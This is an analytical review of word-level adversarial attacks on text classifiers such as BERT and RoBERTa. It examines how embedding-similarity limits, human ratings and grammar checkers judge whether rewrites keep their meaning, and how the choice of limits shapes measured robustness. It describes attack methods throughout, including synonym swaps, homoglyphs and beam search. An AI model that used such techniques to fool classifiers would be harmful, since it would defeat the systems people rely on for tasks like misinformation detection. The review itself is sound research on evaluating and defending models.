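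One of the reviews predicts that a film may please people who love noisy pop soundtracks, but young science fiction fans will leave in disgust. The attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old", and the USE similarity was still 0.92. The sentiment classifier still correctly labelled the review negative. If the minimum allowed similarity is 0.92 or lower, this is a second-order example in which only the similarity model is wrong.

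For comparison, Morris then ran an ordinary attack that replaces words with WordNet synonyms and uses the same similarity model to limit the changes. Each attack targeted nine classifiers, three for each of SNLI, SST-2 and a collection of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, and used 100 texts per dataset. He repeated both attacks at different similarity thresholds, mostly from 0.75 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

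Each threshold gives one point on what Morris calls the constraint robustness curve, which plots the success rate of the synonym attack (vertical axis) against that of the antonym attack (horizontal axis). If a similarity model measures similarity in meaning well, loosening the threshold allows many synonym rewrites before it allows many antonym rewrites, so the curve rises steeply.

The score is the area under the curve divided by the product of the two highest success rates, and the best possible score is 1. In Morris's worked example, the success rates reach 0.7 and 0.3 and the area is 0.105, so the score is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. The table gives the range of scores across the three classifiers for each dataset.

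| Dataset | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.678 to 0.730 | 0.569 to 0.590 |
| SST-2 | 0.423 to 0.511 | 0.290 to 0.407 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.383 to 0.466 | 0.382 to 0.448 |

USE scored higher than BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, for all nine classifiers, though once by only 0.383 to 0.382. Morris's abstract overstates the contrast when it describes USE as effective and BERTScore as nearly ineffectual, and his discussion concedes that neither scored especially well. He reports that the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack at any given point, and infers that most adversarial examples in the literature may be first-order.

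### Paraphrase tests give a different ranking

Before running these attacks, Morris tested both similarity models on pairs of texts already labeled as having the same meaning or different meanings. He measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings. Guessing gives 0.5, and the invented synonym and antonym scores above would give about 0.64.

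| Similarity model | AUC on PAWS | AUC on Adversarial SNLI | AUC on QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.662 | 0.710 | 0.764 |
| USE | 0.608 | 0.635 | 0.827 |

QQP contains pairs of real questions from the website Quora. In PAWS, pairs with different meanings share nearly all their words, as with "trains from Leeds to York" and "trains from York to Leeds". Morris made the Adversarial SNLI set by replacing 10% to 50% of the words in SNLI hypotheses with synonyms or antonyms.

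USE did well on ordinary questions but only a little better than guessing on the two sets whose pairs share most of their words. These sets most resemble the output of a word-level attack. BERTScore beat USE on both of them, although USE ranked higher in the robustness curves. Morris suggests that BERTScore may be better at judging changes of one or two words and USE better at judging larger ones, such as those made by his antonym attack, which always changes at least three words.

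### Are second-order examples really rarer?

Morris concludes that USE works as a constraint and that second-order examples are the less common kind. Chiang and Lee conclude that no threshold on sentence similarity can separate valid swaps from invalid ones. The two views are partly compatible, because USE can be better than BERTScore and still not be good enough. But the claim that second-order examples are rarer is based on a comparison with two weaknesses.

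Morris treats every success of the synonym attack as first-order, which assumes that WordNet synonyms preserve meaning. But his attack doesn't check word senses. PWWS doesn't either, and only 20.2% of its replacements in AG News were synonyms for the right sense. Suppose that at some threshold the synonym attack succeeds on 45 of 100 texts, changing one word in each. If the PWWS figure applied here, about 9 of the 45 rewrites would be first-order and the other 36 second-order.

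The real share is unknown. GPT-2 probably removes some wrong-sense synonyms from Morris's attack, but PWWS has no such filter. The 20.2% may also be too low because it depends on automatic sense labels. The similarity limit would help very little because USE scored the two kinds of synonym alike. If the synonym attack succeeds only slightly more than twice as often as the antonym attack, about half of its rewrites must be faithful for the first-order examples to outnumber the antonym ones.

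The antonym attack is also harder than the synonym attack. It needs three words with suitable antonyms, which a short hypothesis may not contain, while the synonym attack can stop after one swap. Similarity falls as more words change, so even an encoder that scored synonyms and antonyms identically would tend to give the antonym rewrites lower scores. The robustness curve therefore partly measures how many words each attack changed. The test also leaves out one-word changes, though a real attack can reverse the meaning of a review with just one.

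Chiang and Lee also point out that they changed only words that an attack on a classifier had changed, while Morris's antonym attack may change others. Their experiment is closer to the conditions in which attacks use the limit, although it doesn't measure how often an attack ends in a second-order example.

A limit on USE embedding distance tends to reject rewrites that change many words, but it doesn't reliably distinguish good one-word swaps from bad ones.

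### Why shared words count for so much

Encoders have to place texts on every subject in a single space, and most of the distance between two ordinary texts comes from their topics. "Sitting" and "standing" both describe posture, so swapping one for the other barely changes the topic.

*Axis-LoRA* (2026) measured how far embeddings move when one fact in a short personal memory is changed, using three embedding models. The changed fact was the time, the place, a named entity or the event. As a baseline, it also replaced an unrelated content word with a random one. Changing the time moved the embedding 0.3 to 1.1 times as far as the random replacement did, and the other three changes moved it 2.6 to 8 times as far. But no change moved the embedding more than 14% of the average distance between two memories.

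Embeddings can reflect a change in meaning and still have a high cosine similarity. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined text encoders from models that match captions to pictures, and found that adding "not" shifts the embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by 31% of its length. If two embeddings of length 1 differ by 0.31, their cosine similarity is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. A program that checked this direction could detect the negation, but cosine similarity weighs all directions equally, so the score barely drops. These were not the sentence encoders that attacks use, though the arithmetic applies to any encoder.

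Because an attack searches through many candidates, it encounters the encoder's errors more often than a test on random swaps would suggest. Suppose an encoder correctly rejects 95% of candidates that change the meaning. If an attack tries 50 such candidates and the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one is accepted.

The search also favours rewrites that change the meaning, because it keeps those that change the victim model's label, and a reasonably good classifier is more likely to change its label when the meaning has changed. A classifier that never made a mistake would change its label only when the correct label had changed, so every recorded success against it would be a second-order example (a rewrite that changes the correct label). For the same similarity limit, second-order examples should make up a larger share of the successes as victim models improve.

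### Do newer embedding models do better?

Embedding models newer than USE, which dates from 2018, do better on some kinds of change, but they still often make errors on negation, antonyms and swapped roles.

The broadest test comes from Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, who compared 29 embedding models. They began with pairs of paraphrases and made an altered version of one sentence in each pair, in these steps:

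1. A parser turns the sentence into a graph of who does what to whom.
2. A rule changes the graph, for example by negating a verb or swapping two participants.
3. A generator turns the new graph back into a sentence.
4. An entailment model keeps the result only if it contradicts the original with more than 90% confidence.

Two human annotators checked 200 of the altered sentences and judged that 98% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset and annotator, differed in meaning from the original. An embedding model fails on an item if it places the altered sentence at least as close to the original as it places the true paraphrase.

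| Change to the sentence | Share of cases in which models failed |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its antonym | 31% |
| Adding a negation | 29% |
| Swapping roles ("the snake bites the tiger" to "the tiger bites the snake") | 21% |
| Leaving out a detail | 10% |
| Replacing a word with a more general one | 9% |

Differences between texts cannot explain these failures, because each comparison uses versions of the same sentence, though they might explain some of the overlap in Chiang and Lee's results. However, these failure rates combine results from weak and strong models. They also come from a harder task than the usual attack, because the true paraphrase often shares fewer words with the original than the altered sentence does.

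Smaller tests also find high similarity scores for negated sentences. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" as an example of two sentences whose embeddings have a high cosine similarity. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the encoder GTE-large-en-v1.5 placed a reference answer closest to a conclusion written by a language model and second closest to the answer's own negation.

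Much larger encoders still handle some changes poorly. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a 12-billion-parameter KaLM model. Each item had an original sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that shared many words with the original but differed in meaning. A model passed if it placed the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

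Both encoders were nearly perfect when the distractor was about a different person or thing. They did much worse on image captions where only a property or relation had changed. For example, the caption "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" should be closer to "The building contains the parked motorcycle" than to the same caption with "outside" in place of "inside". Rizwan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training lets a model rely on whichever differences are easiest to use, which are often differences in the things the texts mention.

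A newer encoder might therefore stop an attack from changing "Paris" to "Rome" but still let it change "open" to "closed". None of these studies ran an attack that used a newer encoder to limit embedding distance, so we don't know how much the newer encoders would help in practice.

### Faithful paraphrases that score too low

Reliance on shared words also causes the opposite error, in which a limit rejects a rewrite that preserves the meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) shows both errors with one sentence. The encoder gte-base-en-v1.5 gave the sentence a similarity of 0.82 to a paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation, although people had rated the paraphrase's similarity at 0.96. Any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept the negation.

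The error also occurs across whole datasets. *PTEB* (2025) used language models to paraphrase the texts in 20 encoder test datasets. Human raters found the paraphrases highly similar to the originals, but the encoders' average scores fell on 18 of the 20 datasets.

*Sentence Smith* shows that models can score much lower when true paraphrases share fewer words. The average word overlap between paraphrases is 0.9 in one of its two datasets and 0.4 in the other, where ChatGPT wrote more freely worded paraphrases. The best model's combined score on the test fell from 0.95 on the first dataset to 0.80 on the second. The score of LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, fell from 0.97 to 0.54.

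This error matters more for attacks that rephrase whole sentences than for word-level attacks, which usually keep most of the original words. Even so, a limit can exclude a faithful word-level rewrite that swaps many words. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) attacks sentiment classifiers for Bangla by paraphrasing texts or translating them into English and back, and requires a LaBSE similarity of at least 0.7. Such a limit may well exclude some faithful paraphrases whose wording is furthest from the original. It can also admit rewrites that change the meaning. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that LaBSE can overestimate how well very short texts keep their meaning, and they say that one of their own successful paraphrases altered the meaning of the original.

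An attack that wrongly rejects a faithful rewrite can continue and may find another. If it wrongly accepts a rewrite that changes the text's true label, it normally stops and counts as a success.

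## Do human readers agree, and what happens when the limits are tightened?

An encoder's errors matter only if they affect the finished rewrites, and people have to judge whether they do. Morris and colleagues, whose paper set out the four requirements for adversarial examples, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk whether the rewrites kept their meaning, and the workers were not convinced. When the researchers tightened the limits until workers agreed that the meaning was kept, the attack nearly stopped working.

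### What the workers were asked

Workers saw each original and its rewrite side by side, in random order and with the differing characters highlighted. They then rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed that a rewrite should average at least 4, or "agree", to count as preserving meaning. They drew 100 successful rewrites for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings for each rewrite.

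TextFooler averaged 3.28, and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. TextFooler scored 3.41 on IMDB reviews, 3.37 on the short MR reviews and 3.05 on Yelp reviews. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler did better because it also checks sentence similarity with USE. That is plausible but can't be established from these scores, because TextFooler attacked a BERT classifier and the genetic attack targeted an LSTM, an older type of network.

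Some of the rewrites help explain the low ratings. TextFooler changed one reviewer's phrase "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another review, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive, which was somewhat justified because the new wording is more favorable.

The workers often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten workers rating a rewrite chose the most popular of the five answers. An average rating of 3.3 can therefore mean that some workers were satisfied and others were not.

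Earlier studies, including those by Alzantot and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, asked people how "similar" the two texts were. Mechanical Turk has a ready-made questionnaire for this, with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues argue that this wording favors word-level attacks, because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. "The food was good" and "The food was bad" have the same subject and structure, and share three of their four words. A reader could reasonably call them similar but could hardly agree that the change preserved the meaning. The similarity question can therefore lead people to make the same mistake as a sentence encoder. Morris and colleagues give no results from asking workers both questions about the same texts, so how much the wording matters is unknown.

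In a separate test of suspicion, workers read single MR reviews, some original and some altered by TextFooler, and guessed whether each was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with about half the time if the alterations had been undetectable. They caught 570 of 1,000 altered texts and mistook the other 430 for real ones. They also mislabeled 186 of 1,000 originals as altered.

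### Setting the limits by human answers

Morris and colleagues then built the adjusted TextFooler, which keeps TextFooler's search method and changes its limits. They set the new limits in three steps:

1. Workers saw pairs of words and rated whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. From these ratings, the researchers chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between word vectors.
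2. With that cut-off in place, they ran the attack with minimum sentence similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ten workers rated each of 100 rewrites per setting. At 0.98, workers on average agreed that the rewrites preserved meaning.
3. They added LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules, and rejected any rewrite in which it found new errors.

The attack's sentence similarity limit of 0.98 is measured with a BERT sentence encoder fine-tuned for similarity, so it is not comparable with TextFooler's limit of 0.878, which is measured with USE. The appendix by Morris and colleagues describes the BERT encoder, although Chiang and Lee's list of settings gives USE for this attack.

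The table shows the results against BERT classifiers. SNLI and MNLI are the entailment collections, for which nobody collected ratings.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, adjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Attack success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Attack success, adjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

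Tightening the limits cut the attacks' success rate by 71 to 88 percentage points. Workers also found the remaining rewrites harder to spot, and their accuracy at telling altered MR reviews from real ones dropped to 58.8%.

Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts on MR reviews. The original TextFooler succeeded in nine and the adjusted version in one. In that one, the review praised a film's "clever bits", which TextFooler changed to "clever smithereens" and the adjusted attack changed to "clever traits". The second phrase is still odd but easier to follow.

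The researchers picked the sentence limit because workers agreed with its output, so the improved ratings, which average close to 4, are largely what the tuning was meant to produce. The average also covers all rewrites, but the proposed standard applies to each one individually. With a mean of 4.06, many rewrites could fall below 4, and the Yelp average is already slightly below 4.

Morris and colleagues conclude from the drop in success that classifiers are fairly robust to current synonym attacks once the rewrites have to preserve meaning and grammar. But the strict limits probably rejected some faithful rewrites, as Chiang and Lee's counts of lost synonyms suggest, and this could also explain part of the drop.

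To see which limit was doing the work, the researchers removed one at a time:

- Without the word-similarity cut-off, success rose to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset.
- Without the sentence-similarity limit, it rose to between 23% and 45%.
- Without the grammar checker, it rose by less than two percentage points.

So the limit on distance between whole texts, although strict, blocked less than the cut-off on single words. We can't tell which limit did more to preserve meaning, because nobody rated the rewrites from these weakened versions. The grammar checker made little difference, perhaps because few ungrammatical rewrites reached it or because it failed to recognise them.

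### What the grammar checker misses

Before tightening the limits, Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool to check the rewrites for grammatical errors. It found more errors than in the original text in 50% of TextFooler's rewrites and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, "a" or "an" appeared before a plural 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the rewrites, as in "a grates, lanky flick".

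The adjusted attack is reported to introduce no new grammatical errors on any dataset. This result was guaranteed, because LanguageTool counts the errors and the attack already discards any rewrite that LanguageTool flags. Morris and colleagues also note that LanguageTool has trouble parsing some MR reviews, which are in lower case and already split into tokens.

Chiang and Lee noticed that many of the adjusted attack's swaps produced wrong verb forms, so they tested whether LanguageTool could detect such errors. They took 1,039 AG News items in which LanguageTool found no mistakes and changed the verbs by a rule that always makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. They corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs per item, and LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per item.

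If each report corresponds to one corrupted verb, the checker catches about 22% of the corrupted verbs, so an attack that changes one verb at a time would go undetected nearly four times in five. The rate may differ for swaps made by an actual attack, because Chiang and Lee corrupted these verbs by rule instead of taking them from attack output.

Other forms of the original word are more likely to pass the strict similarity cut-offs, and the grammar checker, LanguageTool, misses many of the resulting errors, such as "world oil marketed". Chiang and Lee conclude that the adjusted attack exposes weaknesses in both LanguageTool and the classifier.

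Their objection is compatible with the improved ratings, because a reader can work out what "world oil marketed" means and the workers had to judge meaning, not grammar. A classifier that changes its answer because of a wrong verb ending has also made a real mistake. But the rewrite is ungrammatical, which the attack was supposed to prevent, and an alert reader may notice the error.

### Keeping the verdict and keeping the meaning

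TextFooler has fared better in other studies, mainly because they addressed different questions. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could produce better word-level attacks than algorithms. They gave 43 crowd workers a total of 170 IMDB reviews and asked them to fool a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The workers could replace only single words, had to preserve meaning and grammar, and saw the classifier's response after each change. Four automated attacks then rewrote the same reviews.

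A new group of 120 people rated the sentiment of the texts, and another 120 rated how natural they sounded. Each text received 3.55 ratings on average. The middle columns of the table give the share of reviews whose rewrites fooled the classifier and, among those rewrites, the share in which readers still saw the original sentiment. The last column gives the share of all rewrites in which LanguageTool found more errors than in the original.

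| Who made the rewrite | Classifier fooled | Sentiment kept | More grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 48.8% | 58% | 34.7% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 56.5% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 92.4% |
| Particle swarm attack | 100% | 82% | 22.4% |

TextFooler's 93% is compatible with its meaning rating of 3.41 on the same kind of review, because the readers behind the 93% saw the rewrite without the original and only rated how positive or negative it was. One review called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", and TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest". Readers still gave the review the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of it made the writer's opinion clear. Anyone asked whether the swap preserved the meaning would surely have said no.

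A long review can therefore keep its correct label even when much of its meaning has been lost, so the 93% is not evidence that TextFooler paraphrases faithfully.

The crowd workers fooled the classifier on about half of the reviews, but only 58% of those successful rewrites kept the sentiment, or roughly 28% of all the reviews. Their successful rewrites were also not significantly more natural than the machines'. Mozes and colleagues suggest that replacing single words may be an unrealistic constraint even for people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the workers, who needed about 11 queries for a valid success while TextFooler used over 500. Still, if people who understand a text struggle to change its words without changing its message, a better similarity check may not be enough to fix word-level attacks.

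The evidence most favourable to embedding similarity comes from *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021). The paper compared TextFooler, HotFlip and a new attack, which trains a network to generate whole rewrites of short Yelp reviews. Crowd workers judged whether 50 successful rewrites per method were good paraphrases of the originals, answering "yes", "somewhat yes" or "no" for each. They rated TextFooler's rewrites closest to the originals and HotFlip's furthest away. Average USE similarity ranked the methods in the same order, with scores in one comparison of 0.84 for TextFooler, 0.75 for the new attack and 0.38 for HotFlip.

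Xu and colleagues' result supports the claim that USE can rank three methods whose average scores are far apart, which is weaker than their conclusion that USE scores properly capture semantic similarity. An attack needs USE to sort individual rewrites that differ by a word or two, and Chiang and Lee found that the scores overlap for such rewrites. The ranking also changed when workers judged the sentiment of the rewrites. The new attack preserved sentiment better than TextFooler did, despite having lower USE similarity.

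Chiang and Lee also cite a 2021 human evaluation by Hauser and colleagues, which found that TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE all fail to preserve the meaning of the original text.

### When automatic scores and readers disagree

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2024 competition in which six teams attacked classifiers that detect misinformation. The results allow a direct comparison between automatic scores and human judgments of the same attacks. The official score multiplies three numbers: whether the classifier changed its answer (1 or 0), a semantic score, and a character-level similarity based on Levenshtein distance. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to estimate how closely two texts match in meaning.

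The organisers then had people check rewrites from one task, fact-checking, in which the classifier receives a claim and passages from Wikipedia. The victim model was a RoBERTa classifier hardened by extra training on adversarial examples. For each team, two annotators judged 100 successful rewrites, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled each rewrite as meaning preserved, meaning changed, or no sense. The first two annotators agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement.

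| Team | Main kind of change | Semantic score | Official score | Meaning kept, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Homoglyphs | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% |
| MMU_NLP | Character and word replacement | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | Homoglyphs and split words | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% |
| Palöri | Word replacement | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% |
| OpenFact | Word replacement, insertion and merging | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% |
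| TextTrojaners | Word replacement and removal | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% |

The official ranking is almost exactly the reverse of the annotators' ranking, partly because the official score rewards success rate. SINAI fooled the classifier on only half of the texts, while the last four teams in the table fooled it practically every time. The semantic score doesn't reward success rate, but it also disagrees with the annotators, placing TextTrojaners and OpenFact above MMU_NLP. Across the six teams, the rank correlation between the semantic score and the annotators' percentages is only about 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

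BLEURT is not a cosine between sentence embeddings, so this isn't a direct test of the usual distance limit. OpenFact's entry comes closer. For fact-checking it used CLARE, whose standard version requires a USE similarity of at least 0.7, and annotators accepted 11 out of 100 rewrites. If OpenFact kept the 0.7 threshold, all of those rewrites had passed a limit on embedding distance.

Fact-checking is an unusually hard test for word replacement. Annotators were instructed to count a changed name, year or place as a change of meaning, which is reasonable because changing 1990 to 1991 can make a true claim false. Homoglyphs avoid this problem because the reader still sees the same words. But Przybyła and colleagues note that strangely shaped letters may make readers suspicious, which their evaluation did not measure.

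The team in last place later published its attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025). The attack, an extended version of an existing one, uses beam search and takes its replacements from a masked language model. The abstract reports a success rate above 99% "while preserving the semantic and lexical similarity of the original texts", but in the paper's human check, 7% of the sampled rewrites kept the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

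The sample came only from the fact-checking dataset, and 96% of it consisted of attacks on the hardened RoBERTa model, so the 7% is not an estimate of how BeamAttack would do on other texts or against ordinary classifiers. With about 100 rewrites, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 3% to 14%, so the bottom three teams are hard to tell apart. The choice of victim model may have mattered a good deal. BeamAttack kept 60 partial rewrites at each step and tried 80 replacements per word against the hardened model, compared with 10 and 30 against the ordinary BERT fact-checker, which took it much further down the language model's list of suggestions. Fazla and colleagues say that such settings raise the success rate but lower the quality of the rewrites.

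They blame the changed meanings on masked prediction because it ignores the original word. In one rewrite, a claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants". They suspect that the nonsensical rewrites come largely from deleting words.

BeamAttack also sets no minimum similarity for its rewrites. Once it has found several that fool the classifier, usually ten, it returns the one with the highest BLEURT score. The competition then used BLEURT to grade the result. Because BLEURT is imperfect, choosing the highest-scoring rewrite favours those whose scores are too high, so the semantic score of 0.84 was probably too high as well. Fazla and colleagues suggest filtering replacements by similarity in future, which would add the second stage that their attack lacks.

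## How far do robustness results depend on the restrictions chosen?

Tightening TextFooler's limits cut its success rate by more than 70 percentage points against the same classifiers. A success rate therefore depends on the restrictions as well as the classifier. Measures that drop the fixed distance threshold also depend on both.

### The smallest change that fools a model

Raina and Gales measure robustness one input at a time. An input's minimum perturbation size is the smallest distance at which some allowed rewrite fools the victim model:

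δ̂(x) = min G(x, x̃), over all x̃ ∈ A with F(x̃) ≠ F(x).

They call an input attackable if this minimum is below a strict cut-off (0.15 for TextFooler) and robust if it is above a looser one (0.35).

This definition no longer uses the threshold ε, but it still depends on the allowed set A. Suppose a new rule removes some rewrites from A. If the closest successful rewrite is still allowed, the minimum distance stays the same. Otherwise, the minimum becomes the distance to the closest remaining successful rewrite, which cannot be smaller. If no successful rewrite remains, we can treat the minimum as infinite. Shrinking the allowed set can therefore raise the minimum but never lower it.

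For example, suppose two rewrites of "It never drags" change a sentiment classifier's answer: "It often drags", at a distance of 0.04, and "It never lags", at 0.09. An attack that uses NLTK's stop-word list can replace "never", so the minimum distance is 0.04. TextFooler's list protects "never", which raises the minimum to 0.09 even though the classifier is no more robust. The 0.04 figure also understates the classifier's robustness, because the answer should change for "It often drags".

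When two attacks take their candidates from different sources, neither set of allowed rewrites necessarily contains the other, so the minimum embedding distance of a successful rewrite could be larger for either attack. A search also gives only an upper bound on that minimum, because finding a successful rewrite at 0.09 doesn't rule out an unexamined one at 0.05.

### Do attacks agree on which inputs are easy?

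Raina and Gales used two datasets of short texts, SST film reviews and Twitter messages sorted by emotion. For each of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, they ranked the texts by minimum perturbation size, once with TextFooler and once with BAE. The rank correlations between the two orders ranged from 0.026 to 0.165, so a text's minimum under TextFooler barely predicts its minimum under BAE.

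They then added a fourth model, ELECTRA, and two more attacks, PWWS and IGA, and ran each attack on the SST reviews with its default limits. IGA is an improved version of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Individual attacks made the models misclassify 61% to 85% of the reviews that the models had classified correctly before the attack. At least one of the four attacks succeeded on 96% to 98% of these reviews.

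Raina and Gales conclude that different attacks succeed on different inputs. The overlap must still be large, since any two attacks that each succeed on 80% of inputs share at least 60%. The success rates against BERT were 80.7% for TextFooler, 80.6% for IGA, 78.2% for PWWS and 63.9% for BAE. The combined rate, which counts a review if any of the four attacks succeeded, was 96.1%. It would have been 80.7% if the other attacks had succeeded only where TextFooler did, and about 99.7% if the four had succeeded independently. Some reviews are therefore hard for every attack, but when one attack fails on a review, another usually succeeds.

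The choice of attack can affect how well we can predict which inputs are vulnerable. Raina and Gales trained a small network to pick out the reviews that were attackable for all four models. With TextFooler as the attack, the network scored 0.281 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while a method based on the models' confidence scored 0.110. With BAE, the network and the confidence methods all scored 0.555. We would expect identical scores if none of them could do better than calling every review attackable.

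### Different allowed sets or different distances?

Raina and Gales suggest that the attacks give different results because their pre-transformation restrictions allow different rewrites. TextFooler finds replacements using word vectors and BAE uses a language model, so the closest successful rewrite may be available to only one of them.

But the two attacks also measure distance differently. BAE's perturbation size is the cosine distance between USE embeddings, while TextFooler's also includes the distance between the vectors of the swapped words. Raina and Gales therefore expected BAE's perturbation sizes to be much smaller, and they lowered BAE's cut-off for an attackable input from 0.15 to 0.03 to get a comparable number of attackable inputs.

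This difference in scale could affect a rank correlation because it need not be uniform. Suppose that both of TextFooler's distances must stay under the same threshold, so the larger one determines the size of a rewrite. Replacing a word with a fairly distant one might give a word distance of 0.30 but move the sentence embedding by only 0.02. The rewrite's size would be 0.30 for TextFooler and 0.02 for BAE, so the two attacks could rank inputs differently even if they had chosen identical rewrites.

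The success rates offer some support for the allowed-set explanation. PWWS has no distance limit, so its failures must come from its candidate list or its search. Against BERT, it failed on 21.8% of the reviews, but all four attacks failed on only 3.9%. At least one other attack therefore succeeded on about four-fifths of the reviews where PWWS failed.

That argument doesn't apply to the rank correlations, which come from TextFooler and BAE. To separate the two explanations, one could measure both attacks' rewrites with the same distance and see whether the correlation rises. Raina and Gales did not do this, so differences in distance may explain much of the low correlations.

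### Comparing searches under equal restrictions

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for their genetic attack. According to Morris and colleagues, however, TextFooler accepted replacements with a word similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack used a threshold of 0.75, so the higher rate alone doesn't show that TextFooler had the better search. Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same restrictions against a BERT classifier, using 1,000 MR reviews.

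| Restrictions | Success with TextFooler's greedy search | Success with the genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Adjusted TextFooler's | 10.6% | 12.0% |

The genetic search did better under both sets of restrictions, although it needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's published advantage therefore came from its looser restrictions. The 1.4-point gap under the strict restrictions could be chance in a sample of this size, but the 3.9-point gap under the looser ones probably isn't. Both gaps are far smaller than the effect of the restrictions, which changed each search's result by more than 80 points.

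Yoo and colleagues describe a worse case. Zhang and colleagues claimed in 2019 that their search beat the genetic attack, but they set no constraints to preserve meaning. Yoo and colleagues' own benchmark shows how misleading such a comparison can be. They ran ten search methods or variants with each of three sources of candidates. All three setups required matching parts of speech and a sentence similarity of 0.9, measured with USE for WordNet and BERTScore for the other two. The word-vector setup also required a word similarity of 0.9. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates against BERT classifiers.

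| Dataset | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 29.9% to 47.2% | 53.7% to 74.9% | 72.3% to 96.6% |
| MR | 17.0% to 21.8% | 53.4% to 65.8% | 48.8% to 82.4% |
| SNLI | 18.3% to 20.1% | 46.2% to 52.6% | 68.4% to 89.4% |

On all three datasets, the best search with word vectors did worse than the worst search with either lexical database. On SNLI, changing the search method changed success by less than two points with word vectors, while switching from word vectors to HowNet raised every method's success by at least 49 points. The extra limit on word similarity applied only to word vectors, so these figures don't mean that word vectors are a weak source in general.

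### When the limits leave the search nothing to do

Which search method looks best can also depend on the restrictions. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, attacked BERT classifiers using the words with the 50 nearest vectors as candidate replacements. Their strict setting required a matching part of speech and at least 0.9 for both word similarity and BERTScore. They also ran the attacks with thresholds of 0.7 and with no constraints.

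Besides the usual searches, they tested three crude rules that each try one replacement per word: the closest candidate, the farthest or a random one. They also built DiscreteZOO, which samples a few neighbours of a word and uses the model's responses to estimate a promising direction. The table shows success rates on MR.

| Method | Thresholds of 0.9 | Thresholds of 0.7 | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
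| Closest candidate | 11.1% | 27.0% | 55.5% |
| Random candidate | 11.5% | 33.6% | 68.3% |
| Farthest candidate | 12.3% | 36.1% | 78.3% |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4% | 60.5% | 97.9% |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 17.0% | 78.8% | 99.8% |
| Beam search keeping eight texts | 21.8% | 90.2% | 100% |

At the strict setting of 0.9, the best method in the table beats the worst by about 11 points. At the looser setting of 0.7, the gap is 63 points. DiscreteZOO beats the greedy search at 0.9 but loses to it by 18 points at 0.7, so testing only one setting could make it look like either an improvement or a failure.

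The strict setting shrinks the differences because it leaves few candidates. Berger and colleagues counted an average of 0.72 neighbours per word at a similarity of 0.9 or above. Words with at least one neighbour had 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of words had any. The part-of-speech and BERTScore checks then remove some of these neighbours. When a search has only two or three words to choose from, a more sophisticated method can gain little.

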